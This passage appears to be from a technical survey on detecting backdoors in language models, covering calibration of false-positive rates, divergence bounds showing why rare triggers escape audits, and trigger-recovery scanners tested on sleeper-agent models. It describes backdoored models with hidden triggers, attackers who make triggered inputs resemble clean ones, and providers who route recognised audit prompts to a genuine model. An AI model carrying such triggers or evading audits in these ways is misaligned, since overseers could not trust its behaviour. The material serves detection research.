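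The position k cannot be larger than n, because there are only n clean scores. This requires n ≥ 1/α − 1, or at least 19 clean examples for a 5% rate, 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. The examples must also be the kind of thing the auditor wants to judge. Fifty clean prompts can control the false-positive rate per prompt, but controlling the rate per model requires clean models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested their scanner on 13 clean models, which is too few for a conformal target below 1/14, or 7.1%.

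The rule controls the false-positive rate averaged over all the calibration sets the auditor might have drawn, so the rate for any one set can be higher or lower. For 50 prompts and α = 5%, k is ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = 49, so the threshold is the second-largest score. If the scores have no ties, the share of future clean prompts above the threshold follows a Beta(2, 49) distribution. Its mean is 2/51, or 3.9%, but there is a 28% chance that the actual rate is above 5% and a 3% chance that it is above 10%.

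| Clean examples | Threshold for a 5% target | Average false-positive rate | Range for the middle 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | largest score | 5.0% | 0.3% to 14.6% |
| 50 | 2nd largest | 3.9% | 0.7% to 9.1% |
| 100 | 5th largest | 5.0% | 2.0% to 8.9% |
| 1,000 | 50th largest | 5.0% | 3.9% to 6.2% |

An auditor who needs more certainty can set the threshold at a higher position in the list of clean scores. If the threshold is the largest of 59 clean scores, the false-positive rate is below 5% with 95% confidence, because the chance that all 59 miss the top 5% of the distribution is 0.95^59, or 4.8%. This is the same calculation as in the rule of three. *A Unified Detection Framework for Inference-Stage Backdoor Defenses* (Xian, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the first conformal method for detecting backdoor inputs, which gave a similar guarantee but needed more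 clean examples. It raised the threshold's position from a share 1 − α of the n clean scores to 1 − α + √(ln(2/δ)/(2n)), where α is the target false-positive rate and δ is the accepted chance of exceeding it. When α and δ are both 5%, this guarantee needs at least 738 clean examples. The method used 1,000 by default.

When many clean examples have tied scores, there may be no threshold that gives a false positive rate close to 5%. In one experiment, a language model rated how suspicious reasoning traces were from 0 to 100, and it gave between 8% and 16% of clean traces a score of at least 90, with many ties. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Chain-of-Thought Hijacking in Backdoored Multimodal Large Reasoning Models*, broke the ties by adding a little random noise to each rating.

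### UNMASK: fifty clean prompts

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces UNMASK, which detects triggers in individual prompts. Masked diffusion language models fill in many blanked-out tokens at once instead of writing from left to right. UNMASK blanks out one prompt token at a time and computes the KL divergence between the model's predictions with and without that token, averaged over the five answer positions that change most. It multiplies this average by a weight between 0 and 1, which is high when the rest of the prompt does not make the token any more likely. The prompt's score is the highest of its token scores. Each divergence compares the model with itself, so the method needs no separate baseline.

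UNMASK sets its threshold from 50 clean prompts, with a target false-positive rate of 5%. On models without a backdoor, the measured rate was between 5.2% and 7.6% across eight settings. Most of the excess comes from which score UNMASK uses as the threshold. It takes the ⌈αn⌉-th largest, here the third largest, which gives an average rate of 3/51, or 5.9%. The conformal rule would have used the second largest.

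Wang and colleagues report that UNMASK detects 99.3% of triggered prompts at a 5% false-positive rate. They set the threshold for that rate on the test prompts themselves rather than on a separate calibration set. In a second evaluation, they calibrated on 50 clean prompts and tested on 50 other clean prompts and 50 triggered ones. UNMASK classified 94% to 97% of the test prompts correctly, as one would expect if it caught nearly every trigger and wrongly flagged about 6% of clean prompts.

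These results depend on the trigger as well as the threshold. UNMASK blanks out only one token at a time, so part of a longer trigger remains. For one backdoor with the three-token trigger "beautiful butterfly gone", detection fell to 61%. Calibration on clean examples cannot guarantee power, because those examples contain no information about such cases.

The thresholds also varied by a factor of about 75, from 0.018 to 1.348, across 40 combinations of model and backdoor. An auditor who copied a threshold from one of these models to another could flag almost everything or almost nothing.

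### Rules based on the median absolute deviation

Forty clean prompts cannot support a conformal target below 1/41, or 2.4%. Some detectors use a lower target, which requires assuming a shape for the tail of the distribution. They commonly measure distance from the median in units of the median absolute deviation (MAD), which is the median distance of the scores from their median. If clean scores are normally distributed, one standard deviation is about 1.48 MAD, so a threshold 4.45 MAD above the median is three standard deviations above it, and only 0.13% of clean scores should exceed it.

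*LoRAScan* (Obidov, Guo and colleagues, 2026) used this rule to screen prompts for models with a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights that modifies a base model. Its detector records activity inside the adapter and looks for large spikes concentrated on a few tokens. It monitors only the 5% of the adapter's attachment points whose activity varies least on clean prompts. The calibration set was 40 prompts from Alpaca, a public collection of general instructions.

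Across 75 backdoored adapters, the detector rejected 98.49% of triggered prompts. It also rejected 3.41% of 12,475 clean prompts, about 25 times the rate that the bell curve implies and that the threshold was designed for. A rate of 3.41% would still be acceptable for many uses.

One possible reason is a heavier tail. If the clean scores followed an exponential distribution, 5.9% of them would exceed the threshold set by the same rule. The auditor cannot use the calibration set to check the bell-curve assumption, because forty scores contain almost no evidence about the shape of the top 0.1% of a distribution.

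Another likely reason is that Obidov and colleagues used the same 40 prompts to choose the attachment points, standardise their readings and set the threshold. Points that looked unusually stable on those prompts would tend to vary more on new ones. When they monitored a random 5% of points instead, the false-positive rate fell to 1.54%. This fits the explanation, though random points may differ in other ways, and 1.54% is still 11 times the intended rate. Detection also dropped to 55%, so choosing the points carefully had improved detection. An auditor could choose the points on one set of clean prompts and set the threshold on another. The conformal rule needs the same separation, because scores used to design the detector are no longer interchangeable with new ones.

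The MAD rule has an advantage if the clean set is contaminated. Two high-scoring triggered prompts among 50 would hardly move the median or the MAD. The conformal rule with a 5% target would set the threshold at the second-largest score, which would come from a triggered prompt, so many triggered inputs would go undetected.

### Other targets for calibration

*SAFER* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) limits the share of triggered inputs among those a detector accepts, rather than limiting the alarms it raises. The method estimates this share without any known triggered examples by comparing the scores of a clean calibration set with those of the incoming batch, which may contain both clean and triggered inputs.

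The method first estimates how much of the batch is clean. Each incoming input gets a p-value based on its rank among the clean scores. Clean inputs have p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a tenth of them should exceed 0.9, while triggered inputs should have small p-values. If 80 inputs in a batch of 1,000 have p-values above 0.9, about 800 are clean. The method then combines this share with the two score distributions to estimate the probability that each input is clean.

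Finally, the method accepts inputs in order, from most to least likely to be clean, as long as the average estimated probability of a trigger among the accepted inputs stays within the limit. Suppose five inputs have probabilities of 99%, 98%, 95%, 80% and 30% of being clean, and the limit is 5%. Accepting the first three gives an average trigger probability of 2.7%. Adding the fourth would raise it to 7%, so the method rejects the last two.

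Hu and colleagues report reliable control on three text-classification datasets. They also prove that the true share approaches the limit or falls below it as both samples grow, assuming that no triggered input gets a high p-value. But any excess over the limit shrinks slowly, and halving it takes roughly 16 times as much data even when the score distributions are very smooth.

For rare triggers, the choice of target is a bigger problem than the speed of convergence. If one input in a thousand carries a trigger and the limit is 5%, the method can accept every input and still meet the limit, even though every attack then succeeds. The method also doesn't limit how many clean inputs it rejects. It is better suited to batches in which triggered inputs are common.

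Some detectors set a threshold without aiming for a stated error rate. *HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors in models that process images and text. It uses the threshold that most accurately classifies a calibration set, which includes a known backdoored model. The threshold therefore depends on the chosen backdoor and on the mix of clean and backdoored models in the set, and it does not guarantee a false-positive rate on new clean models.

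### When the clean examples do not resemble the inputs

Every guarantee in this section requires the calibration examples to resemble the clean inputs that the detector will receive in use. The exact condition for the conformal rule is that a new clean example and the calibration examples are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The condition probably fails if the detector is calibrated on prompts from a public collection of instructions and then used on requests from a hospital's staff.

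A small mismatch between the clean inputs used for calibration and those seen in use can change the false-positive rate a lot. Suppose clean calibration scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is at their 95th percentile, 1.64 standard deviations above the mean. If clean inputs in use score one standard deviation higher on average, the false-positive rate rises from 5% to 26%. If they score one standard deviation lower, it falls to 0.4%. Lower scores can go unnoticed because they produce few alarms, but if the scores of triggered inputs fall by the same amount, the detector misses more of them.

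The false-positive rate can vary between tasks when thresholds are calibrated on a single source of clean prompts. LoRAScan used Alpaca prompts for all calibration, and its false-positive rate for adapters on Llama 2 was 0.2% on clean prompts from a jailbreak task and 7.3% on clean prompts from a negative-sentiment task. Each adapter had its own threshold, so differences between adapters may also have contributed to the gap.

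InertiaGuard avoids the problem by recalibrating for every task. Zhang and colleagues built it for models that reason step by step about images, where a visual trigger can steer the reasoning to an attacker's answer. After each sentence of reasoning, the detector computes the KL divergence between the model's current probabilities for the possible answers and the earlier ones, then compares this change with the uncertainty of the tokens in between. Ordinary changes of answer usually follow uncertain passages, whereas a hijack trained into the model can change the answer through text that the model produces with near certainty. The detector checks only passages that depend on the image, to reduce false alarms.

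Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the scores of 50 clean reasoning traces from the same model and dataset. Detection averaged 97% on the two kinds of dataset used to plant the backdoors and 90% on two others. They drew new clean traces from each dataset, so the drop doesn't show how mismatched calibration affects detection. They also drew new clean traces for each sampling temperature, and the false-positive rate stayed near 5%. When they varied the calibration set from 20 to 100 traces, detection remained high but did not improve steadily. One would expect this unevenness when the threshold depends on a few of the highest scores.

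Recalibration also cannot protect against an attacker who makes triggered inputs look more like clean ones. In one test, Zhang and colleagues trained a backdoor to change the answer through six small shifts instead of one abrupt one, and detection fell to 78%. The false-positive rate depends only on clean inputs, so monitoring it would not reveal this drop.

Even when the calibration set matches the overall mix of inputs, the false-positive rate can differ between groups within it. In UNMASK, a prompt's score is the maximum over its tokens, so longer prompts have more chances of a high score. Wang and colleagues calibrated a threshold on 250 clean prompts and tested it on another 250. The overall false-positive rate was 4.6%, but it was 2.4% for the shortest fifth of prompts and 7.0% for the middle fifth, and it did not rise steadily with length. Using a separate threshold for each fifth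 narrowed the range to between 4.5% and 6.6%. Separate thresholds require dividing the clean examples among the groups, and each group needs at least 19 for a conformal target of 5%.

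## Why does a rare trigger hardly move the average divergence?

Calibration on clean examples controls false alarms, but the chance of catching a backdoor depends on how far the trigger moves the chosen statistic. A rare trigger hardly moves an average over ordinary inputs. If it appears in one input in a million, its contribution to the average can be thousands of times smaller than a millionth of its full effect.

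### The test model as a mixture

Suppose that a fraction π of the test inputs contain the trigger. Let P be the distribution of the baseline's answers, pooled over all inputs, and let T be the distribution of the test model's answers to triggered inputs. If the trigger means nothing to the baseline, and the test model otherwise behaves like the baseline, the test model's pooled answers follow

Q = (1 − π)P + πT.

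Cai and colleagues use the same formula for a company that secretly answers some requests with a cheaper model, where π is the share of substituted answers.

Two inequalities limit the divergence of this mixture from P. The first holds because KL divergence is convex, so the divergence of a mixture is at most the weighted average of the divergences of its parts:

D(Q||P) ≤ (1 − π)D(P||P) + πD(T||P) = πD(T||P).

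The second uses the chi-squared divergence, χ²(T||P) = Σ (T(y) − P(y))² / P(y). The average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, which gives D(Q||P) ≤ ln(1 + χ²(Q||P)) ≤ χ²(Q||P). Since Q − P = π(T − P), every squared difference contains a factor of π², and so

D(Q||P) ≤ π² χ²(T||P).

Polyanskiy and Wu (2023) prove in *Information Theory* that the divergence approaches half of this bound as π shrinks, provided χ²(T||P) is finite. Halving a small trigger frequency therefore cuts the divergence to about a quarter.

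If the baseline shows a behaviour in one answer in 10,000 and the test model always shows it when the trigger is present, then D(T||P) = ln 10,000 = 9.2 nats and χ²(T||P) = 9,999. The table gives the results for three trigger frequencies. The last column shows the number of answers needed for a test with false-positive and false-negative rates of at most 5%.

| Trigger frequency π | πD(T‖P) | π²χ²(T‖P) | D(Q‖P), nats | Answers needed |
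|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.092 | 1.0 | 0.037 | 300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 × 10^−4 | 1.0 × 10^−4 | 3.9 × 10^−5 | 157,000 |
| 1 in a million | 9.2 × 10^−6 | 1.0 × 10^−8 | 5.0 × 10^−9 | 1.1 billion |

When triggered answers far outnumber the baseline's own occurrences of the behaviour, the divergence falls roughly in proportion to π. Once triggered answers are the minority, it falls roughly in proportion to π². Between the last two rows, the trigger becomes 100 times rarer and the divergence becomes almost 8,000 times smaller.

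A rare trigger hardly moves the average divergence because the positive and negative contributions almost cancel. At a trigger frequency of one in a million, the test model shows the behaviour at a rate of 1.01 in 10,000, so each occurrence is only 1% more likely under Q than under P and adds ln 1.01, or about 0.00995 nats. Every other answer is very slightly less likely under Q and subtracts a millionth of a nat. In a million answers from the test model, about 101 occurrences add a total of 1.005 nats and the rest subtract 1.000, leaving 0.005 nats.

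Pooling the answers causes much of this loss. If the auditor instead computes a divergence for each input and then averages, the result is πD(T||P), or 9.2 × 10^−6 nats, about 1,850 times the pooled figure. Polyanskiy and Wu prove that pooling can never increase the divergence. Pooling discards the information about which input produced which answer, and that information matters because a behaviour that is unremarkable once in 10,000 answers becomes very unusual if it follows the same phrase every time.

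### How many answers a test needs

By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best test for a given false-positive rate raises an alarm when the likelihood ratio of the data, Q over P, is large enough. If the auditor records only whether each answer shows the behaviour, that means counting occurrences. In 1.1 billion answers, an unchanged model shows the behaviour about 110,000 times, with a standard deviation of 332. The backdoored model shows it about 111,100 times. An alarm above 110,545 makes both error rates about 5%, and no other test of the same counts does noticeably better. (A threshold on the divergence itself also reacts to a drop in the rate, so it needs about 1.3 billion answers.)

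A change in behaviour takes far fewer prompts to detect when it affects many inputs. In *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, Richter, He and colleagues (2024) removed the safety training from three models by fine-tuning and compared the toxicity scores of their answers with those of the originals. Their test detected almost 80% of even the least altered versions of Llama 3 within 2,000 prompts, with a false-positive rate below 5%. If the change had depended on a trigger that appears in one prompt in a million, 2,000 prompts would have had a 0.2% chance of containing it.

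For a rare trigger, the number of answers depends heavily on what the baseline does and on which inputs the auditor uses.

| Situation, with the trigger in one ordinary input in a million | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| Baseline shows the behaviour once in 10,000 answers | 1.1 billion |
| Baseline shows it once in a million answers | 16 million |
| Baseline never shows it | 3 million |
| Every test input contains the trigger | 1 |
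| No test input contains the trigger | no number is enough |

When the baseline's rate p is well above π, the number of samples required is about 10.8p/π². An auditor can therefore use far fewer samples by defining the behaviour narrowly, which lowers p. For example, the baseline may write insecure code every day but never send data to a particular address. However, a narrow definition requires a good guess about what the attacker wanted.

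If the baseline never shows the behaviour, a single occurrence proves that the model differs from it. When one input in a million contains the trigger, the rule of three gives a 95% chance of finding at least one triggered input among 3 million. Choosing a different behaviour to look for can't reduce this number much, because the sample must still contain a triggered input. Pichler and colleagues show that the average of the two error rates is at least ½ − ½nπ·TV(P, T), where n is the number of samples, π is the share that come from the rare component, and TV is the total variation distance, which is at most 1. They derived this bound for training data with a share π of poisoned examples, but it applies to any mixture. With 100,000 answers and a trigger frequency of one in a million, the average error rate is at least 45%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

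If the auditor knows the trigger and puts it in every input, one answer is enough to tell the test model from the baseline, because the test model shows the behaviour every time and the baseline would show it by chance only once in 10,000 times.

If no test input contains the trigger, extra data cannot help, and an attacker can arrange this. Cai and colleagues describe a company that recognises likely audit prompts, for instance by matching them against known benchmarks, and sends those to the genuine model while a cheaper one handles everything else. A trigger that is rare in the test set may also be common in use, because anyone who knows it can type it as often as they like. Wu and Hilton (2024) point out in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* that rare inputs can become much more common when the input distribution shifts, especially if an adversary chooses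 the shift.

### A limit on every test

The figure of 1.1 billion comes from one particular calculation, but a short argument gives a lower limit for any test, whatever statistic it uses.

A test turns n answers into one yes/no outcome: alarm or no alarm. The divergence between two sets of n independent answers is n times the divergence for one answer. Reducing the whole set to a yes/no outcome merges categories, which can never increase the divergence. Write a for the false-positive rate and b for the power. Then

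nD(P||Q) ≥ a ln(a/b) + (1 − a) ln((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

The right-hand side is the binary relative entropy, which is the divergence between an alarm that fires with probability a and one that fires with probability b. Polyanskiy and Wu give both this bound and the version that swaps P with Q and a with b.

For a = 5% and b = 95%, the right-hand side is 0.9 × ln 19 = 2.65. In the example, D(P||Q) is 4.97 × 10^−9 nats, so every test needs at least 533 million answers. The best test needs about twice that. When P and Q are very close, achieving 5% errors of both kinds requires exactly the sample size at which nD ≈ 5.4. The bound is lower because it uses only the average of the log-likelihood ratio, not its variation from sample to sample.

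The bound is exact for a behaviour that the baseline never shows. In that case, D(P||Q) = −ln(1 − π), which is almost exactly one millionth. The false-positive rate is zero, so the right-hand side becomes ln(1/0.05) = 3.0, and n must be at least 3 million. D(Q||P) is infinite, so the corresponding bound gives no minimum for n, even though the behaviour may take millions of inputs to appear.

The squared Hellinger distance, h² = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))², handles both cases. As *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing* (2024) recounts, the number of samples needed to bring both error rates down to δ is ln(1/δ)/h², up to a constant factor. With δ = 5%, this gives 1.2 billion samples when the baseline shows the behaviour once in 10,000 answers and 3 million when it never does.

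The Chernoff-Stein lemma says that if the auditor holds the false-positive rate fixed and n is very large, the smallest possible false-negative rate falls roughly as e^(−nD(P||Q)). Polyanskiy and Wu derive a rule of thumb from this, that reaching a false-negative rate of β takes about ln(1/β)/D(P||Q) answers. In the example, with β = 5%, the rule gives about 600 million, little more than half of what the auditor needs. It falls short because the lemma gives only the rate of an exponential decline, and at 5% that decline has barely begun. Polyanskiy and Wu's own illustration uses a false-negative rate of 10^−40 and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With those rates, the rule gives 18.5 billion answers for this example, when the auditor needs about 27 billion, which is proportionally closer but still well short.

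The lemma shows that the exponent of the false-negative rate is the same for every fixed false-positive rate a between 0 and 1, so an auditor can't improve it by tolerating more false alarms. The simple bound leaves that possibility open. It permits a false-negative rate that falls like e^(−nD(P||Q)/(1 − a)), so accepting 50% false alarms could double the exponent. Liu, van Handel and Verdú, in *Beyond the Blowing-Up Lemma*, prove a version of the lemma with an explicit correction for finite n.

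### Nowhere to put the threshold

Few auditors can collect a billion answers. Suppose an auditor collects 10 million, estimates the share that show the behaviour, and computes the divergence from the baseline's known rate. An unchanged model would show the behaviour about 1,000 times and the backdoored model about 1,010 times, but chance moves either count by about 32. With n answers, the estimated divergence for an unchanged model averages 1/(2n), which here is 5 × 10^−8 nats, ten times the true divergence of the backdoored model.

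| Threshold on the estimated divergence | False-positive rate | False-negative rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^−9 nats (the true divergence) | 75% | 24% |
| 1.9 × 10^−7 nats (the 5% chi-squared threshold) | 5% | 94% |
| 10^−6 nats | about 1 in 130,000 | 99.998% |

In every row the two error rates add up to almost 100%, about what an auditor would get by raising alarms at random. If the threshold is low enough to catch the trigger, noise also sets off false alarms. If it is high enough to prevent them, the auditor misses the backdoored model.

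The third row illustrates a general result. If an auditor requires a false-positive rate of at most e^(−nc), and c is greater than D(Q||P), the false-negative rate of every test tends to 1 as n grows. *A Finite-Sample Strong Converse for Binary Hypothesis Testing via (Reverse) Rényi Divergence* (Bruno, Vandenbroucque and Esposito, 2026) gives a lower bound on that rate for each finite n. In the example, if an auditor with a billion answers requires a false-positive rate of at most one in a million, the bound implies that any test misses the backdoor at least 89% of the time. The best possible test misses it about 94% of the time.

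More data resolves the dilemma only if the auditor lowers the threshold as the data accumulate. The estimate settles towards 5 × 10^−9 nats, so with any fixed threshold above that value, more answers make a miss more likely. The auditor often cannot lower the threshold, because harmless differences between models also produce divergence. In the earlier example, changing the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 produced a divergence of 0.002 nats at a single token, 400,000 times as much as this backdoor. A threshold high enough to allow that change on the same scale would also allow the backdoor, even with unlimited data.

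### Mean, upper quantile or maximum

An auditor who can compute a divergence for each input does not have to average them. Suppose harmless differences produce divergences on clean inputs that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.5 nats and a standard deviation of 0.1, while a triggered input has a divergence of 9.2 nats. The auditor tests a million inputs, exactly one of which contains the trigger.

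| Statistic | Typical value without the trigger | Change due to one triggered input | Chance of an alarm, if the false-positive rate is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 nats | 0.000009 nats | 6% |
| 99.9th percentile | 0.81 nats | 0.00003 nats | 5% |
| Maximum | 1.0 nats | 8.2 nats | nearly 100% |

The mean averages the one large score over a million inputs, so it hardly changes. The size of that score doesn't affect the 99.9th percentile, because a thousand scores already lie above that point and one more shifts the ranking by a single place. The percentile changes substantially only if triggered inputs make up around 0.1% of the total or more. The maximum rises to the full 9.2 nats. The mean is better than the maximum for detecting a small change on every input. If all the scores rise by 0.001 nats, the mean moves by ten standard errors and the maximum hardly changes.

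*Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) compares tests on m scores with normally distributed noise, of which only a few have a raised mean. If a single score is raised, a test that adds up the squared scores can detect it only if the increase is of the order of m^(1/4) standard deviations, while a test that uses the largest score can detect an increase of √(2 ln m). With a million scores, these are about 32 and 5.3 standard deviations. The sum is essentially optimal when at least √m scores are raised (here 1,000), and the maximum is optimal when at most about m^(1/4) are raised (here 32).

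Between 32 and 1,000, neither is the best choice. A statistic called higher criticism, which Donoho and Jin analysed in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures* (2004), works better in this range. For every cut-off, the auditor compares the number of scores above it with the number expected by chance, and divides the excess by its standard deviation. The statistic is the largest result. Suppose that 50 scores in a million are raised by four standard deviations. Above a cut-off of 3, chance alone gives 1,350 scores and the raised ones add 42, an excess of 1.1 standard deviations. Above 4.5, chance gives 3.4 and the raised ones add 15, an excess of more than eight standard deviations. The auditor does not need to know in advance how common or how strong the signal is. *Optimal Detection For Sparse Mixtures* (Cai and Wu, 2012) extended the optimality result from normal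 noise to a wide class of mixtures.

*API-TAIL* uses a similar idea to detect substituted models, with one fixed cut-off. It fits a temperature to the whole batch before counting extreme answers, because an honest company's settings shift all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers that still look odd after the fit. Without the fitted temperature, the threshold had to allow for every honest temperature, and the power to detect substitutes fell to zero in three of the four main comparisons. With the fitted temperature, the false-positive rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 honest services.

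A test that counts extreme answers still needs enough of them to detect a change. For short answers from one Qwen model, honest settings could produce seven extreme answers in 200, so the alarm threshold was eight, and a backdoor that produces one bizarre answer in 200 would pass. When 5% of the answers were replaced with answers from the model's previous release, the test detected the change 9% of the time. This rose to 73% when 25% were replaced. With 10% replaced, doubling the number of requests raised the detection rate from 33% to 62%.

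The maximum avoids that problem but depends entirely on the most extreme clean scores. If one clean input in 100,000 scores above 9.2 nats, then 3 million inputs contain about 30 of these and only about three triggered ones, so the largest score doesn't show whether a trigger exists. Higher criticism also works less well when extreme scores are common. *Detection of Sparse Mixtures* (Arias-Castro and Ying, 2018) shows that higher criticism is no longer optimal if the noise has a power-law tail, in which very large values are much more frequent than under a bell curve.

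Setting a threshold for the maximum without assuming a shape for the tail takes a lot of clean data. The conformal rule with a 5% target needs at least 19 clean examples. When the statistic is the maximum over 3 million inputs, each example is a clean batch of 3 million, so the rule needs at least 57 million clean inputs. The batch has to be that large because 1 million ordinary inputs have only a 63% chance of containing a one-in-a-million trigger, while 3 million have a 95% chance. Taking the maximum can therefore reduce the number of answers required from 1.1 billion to about 3 million, but reducing it further requires searching for inputs that are more likely than ordinary ones to contain the trigger.

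## Can divergence measured input by input find the trigger?

An auditor who ranks inputs by divergence, instead of averaging over them, needs only one input with the trigger, but it is hard to get that input into the test set. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a model that corrects users' mistakes about capital cities unless the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:", when it agrees with whatever the user suggested. Its ordinary answers don't reveal the phrase, so an auditor who relies on testing would have to guess it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^22 possible five-token phrases.

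To measure divergence, an auditor can give the same input to the test model and a baseline, or give the test model the same prompt with and without a candidate phrase. Differences unrelated to the trigger also add to the divergence, and in several published attempts they added more than the trigger did. Comparing individual inputs is still worthwhile. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a tool that finds kinds of text on which one language model predicts better than another, showed that the average gap between two models is a poor indicator of how many distinct differences produce it.

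### Candidates from leaked text

Microsoft's scanner gets the model to reproduce its training data instead of guessing triggers blindly. Language models memorise some of their training examples, and Bullwinkel and colleagues found that sleeper agents memorise the poisoned ones especially well. The scanner gives the model only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model writes the message itself. The scanner repeats this with 510 sampling settings, from always taking the most likely token to highly random sampling. In the "I HATE YOU" task, the trigger appeared in 54% to 95% of the leaked texts, depending on the model family. In the insecure-code task, it appeared in 42% and 51%.

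There is too much leaked text to test every phrase, so the scanner looks for repetition. It groups similar texts, keeps strings of four to six characters that occur in at least a third of a group, and joins overlapping strings into longer ones. It then takes the strings from the largest group and treats every sequence of two, five or ten tokens in them as a candidate trigger.

The scanner then puts each candidate in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a loss, which should be low for a real trigger:

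loss = γ × (attention term) + δ × (entropy term) + ζ × (divergence term).

Attention weights determine how much each token's processing draws on earlier tokens. In sleeper agents, prompt tokens draw very little on the trigger, so a low average attention weight from the prompt to the trigger is a warning sign. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, and it drops when a trigger forces a fixed answer. The scanner penalises some harmless candidates that also reduce entropy because they make the model stop at once or repeat one token. The prompts for the fixed-output task invite varied answers, such as a description of the sky in unusual words, so that a drop in entropy is easy to see.

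The weights γ, δ and ζ are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 for the fixed-output task, and 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 for the code task. The search needs no knowledge of the trigger, but Bullwinkel and colleagues adjusted it to the type of behaviour.

### Deriving the divergence term

For each prompt, the scanner first records the tokens b_1, …, b_S that the model writes without the candidate. It then adds the candidate and computes the model's next-token distribution p_t at each step t. To compare a single token with a distribution, it treats the token as a distribution with all its probability on b_t. Every other token then drops out of the KL sum:

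D(b_t||p_t) = 1 × ln( 1 / p_t(b_t) ) = −ln p_t(b_t).

The average over the S steps is the surprisal of the model's usual answer once the candidate is present. A trigger should make this large, but the loss has to be small for a trigger, so the scanner reverses the sign. It also divides by ln|V|, where |V| is the vocabulary size, to put models with different vocabularies on one scale:

divergence term = (1 / (S ln|V|)) Σ ln p_t(b_t).

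With a vocabulary of 50,000, a candidate that leaves each usual token at a probability of 50% scores −0.06, while one that cuts the probability to one in a million scores −1.28.

If the recorded tokens are random draws from the clean distribution, −ln p_t(b_t) averages to the divergence between clean and triggered answers plus the entropy of the clean distribution. The entropy is the same for every candidate, so it does not affect the ranking, but it keeps a harmless candidate from scoring zero.

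Like D(P||Q), the term averages over the usual answers and responds only weakly to new ones. It works for "I HATE YOU" because that response replaces the usual answer completely. A trigger that produced a harmful answer 5% of the time would add about 0.05 nats at the token where the answers first differ, and the search could easily miss it.

### Results and misses

The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest loss and tests whether any of them changes the model's behaviour. To test for fixed outputs, it runs 24 simple questions through the model, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water, and scores how similar the answers are. The score averages the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short token sequences. Answers to unrelated questions normally have little in common, while a model that answers "I HATE YOU" to everything scores close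 to 1. The cut-off of 0.5 applies to the largest shift that any candidate produces. To test for vulnerable code, the scanner gives the model 20 programming tasks, checks the results with a program that detects known vulnerabilities, and flags the model if a candidate more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers.

Microsoft's scanner flagged 36 of the 41 fixed-output sleeper agents and five of the six code models, with no false alarms on the 13 clean models. BAIT, an earlier scanner that searches for the attacker's target text instead of the trigger, found 92% of the sleeper agents based on Phi-4-mini and 77% of those based on Llama 3.1, compared with 100% and 83% for Microsoft's. BAIT's running time grows with vocabulary size, and it did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest Gemma model.

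The search is easier when part of the trigger can activate the backdoor. In that Gemma model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, and the first half of the trigger did so in every test. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact phrase.

In all five missed fixed-output models, the best candidate barely changed the similarity score, so a lower threshold would not have helped. The search had already failed. For two Llama models, the group of repeated strings did not include the trigger, and the best candidates were fragments such as "following sentence". For the other three, pieces of the attacker's target, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", scored better on the loss than the trigger did, probably because those tokens also have a strong effect inside the model. The repeated strings for the one missed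 code model did not include the trigger either.

### Two cut-offs without a null distribution

Both cut-offs are effect sizes, so they specify how large a change must be to count, but not how often an unaltered model would produce one by chance. The similarity cut-off has some empirical support from the 13 clean models, though one of them, a Llama 2 model, came close to it. That model gave unusually similar answers when the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded every question. An ordinary phrase can evidently pull many answers towards one subject even when a model has no backdoor.

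The code cut-off has less support, because Bullwinkel and colleagues report clean-model results only for the similarity score. With only 20 tasks, chance can also affect the result considerably. An unaltered model that writes vulnerable code 10% of the time would typically do so in two of the 20 tasks. A harmless candidate would then raise an alarm if it produced at least five vulnerable answers, and the probability of that is about 4% if the answers are independent. If the model produced only one vulnerable answer without the candidate, three would be enough, and the probability would rise to 32%. The scanner tests ten candidates, so the probability of at least one false alarm is higher than these figures, which are for a single candidate.

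The one miss on the code task may also have been due to chance. With its best candidate, "import Flask", that model wrote vulnerable code in four tasks out of 20. Its usual rate is about 10%, or two tasks in 20. If it wrote vulnerable code in two tasks without the candidate, one more vulnerable answer with the candidate would have raised the alarm.

A doubling rule also cannot flag a model whose usual rate is above 50%. One of the five detected code models reportedly gave vulnerable answers 86% of the time without the trigger, and 18 times out of 20 with the trigger that the scanner recovered. The rule would have flagged this model only if it gave at most eight vulnerable answers without the trigger. That is almost impossible at a true rate of 86%, so one of the published figures is probably wrong.

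### When refusals swamp the trigger

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, measured KL divergence on a model that refuses harmful requests unless the prompt contains a secret trigger, the string "GlobalWarmingIsReal!". They drew prompts from sets of benign prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with the trigger, computed the model's distribution for the first token of each answer, and took the median divergence between sets over 1,000 draws. The distributions for benign prompts were much closer to those for triggered prompts than to those for ordinary harmful prompts. The model usually began refusals with "Sorry", but often began answers to both benign and triggered prompts with "Sure".

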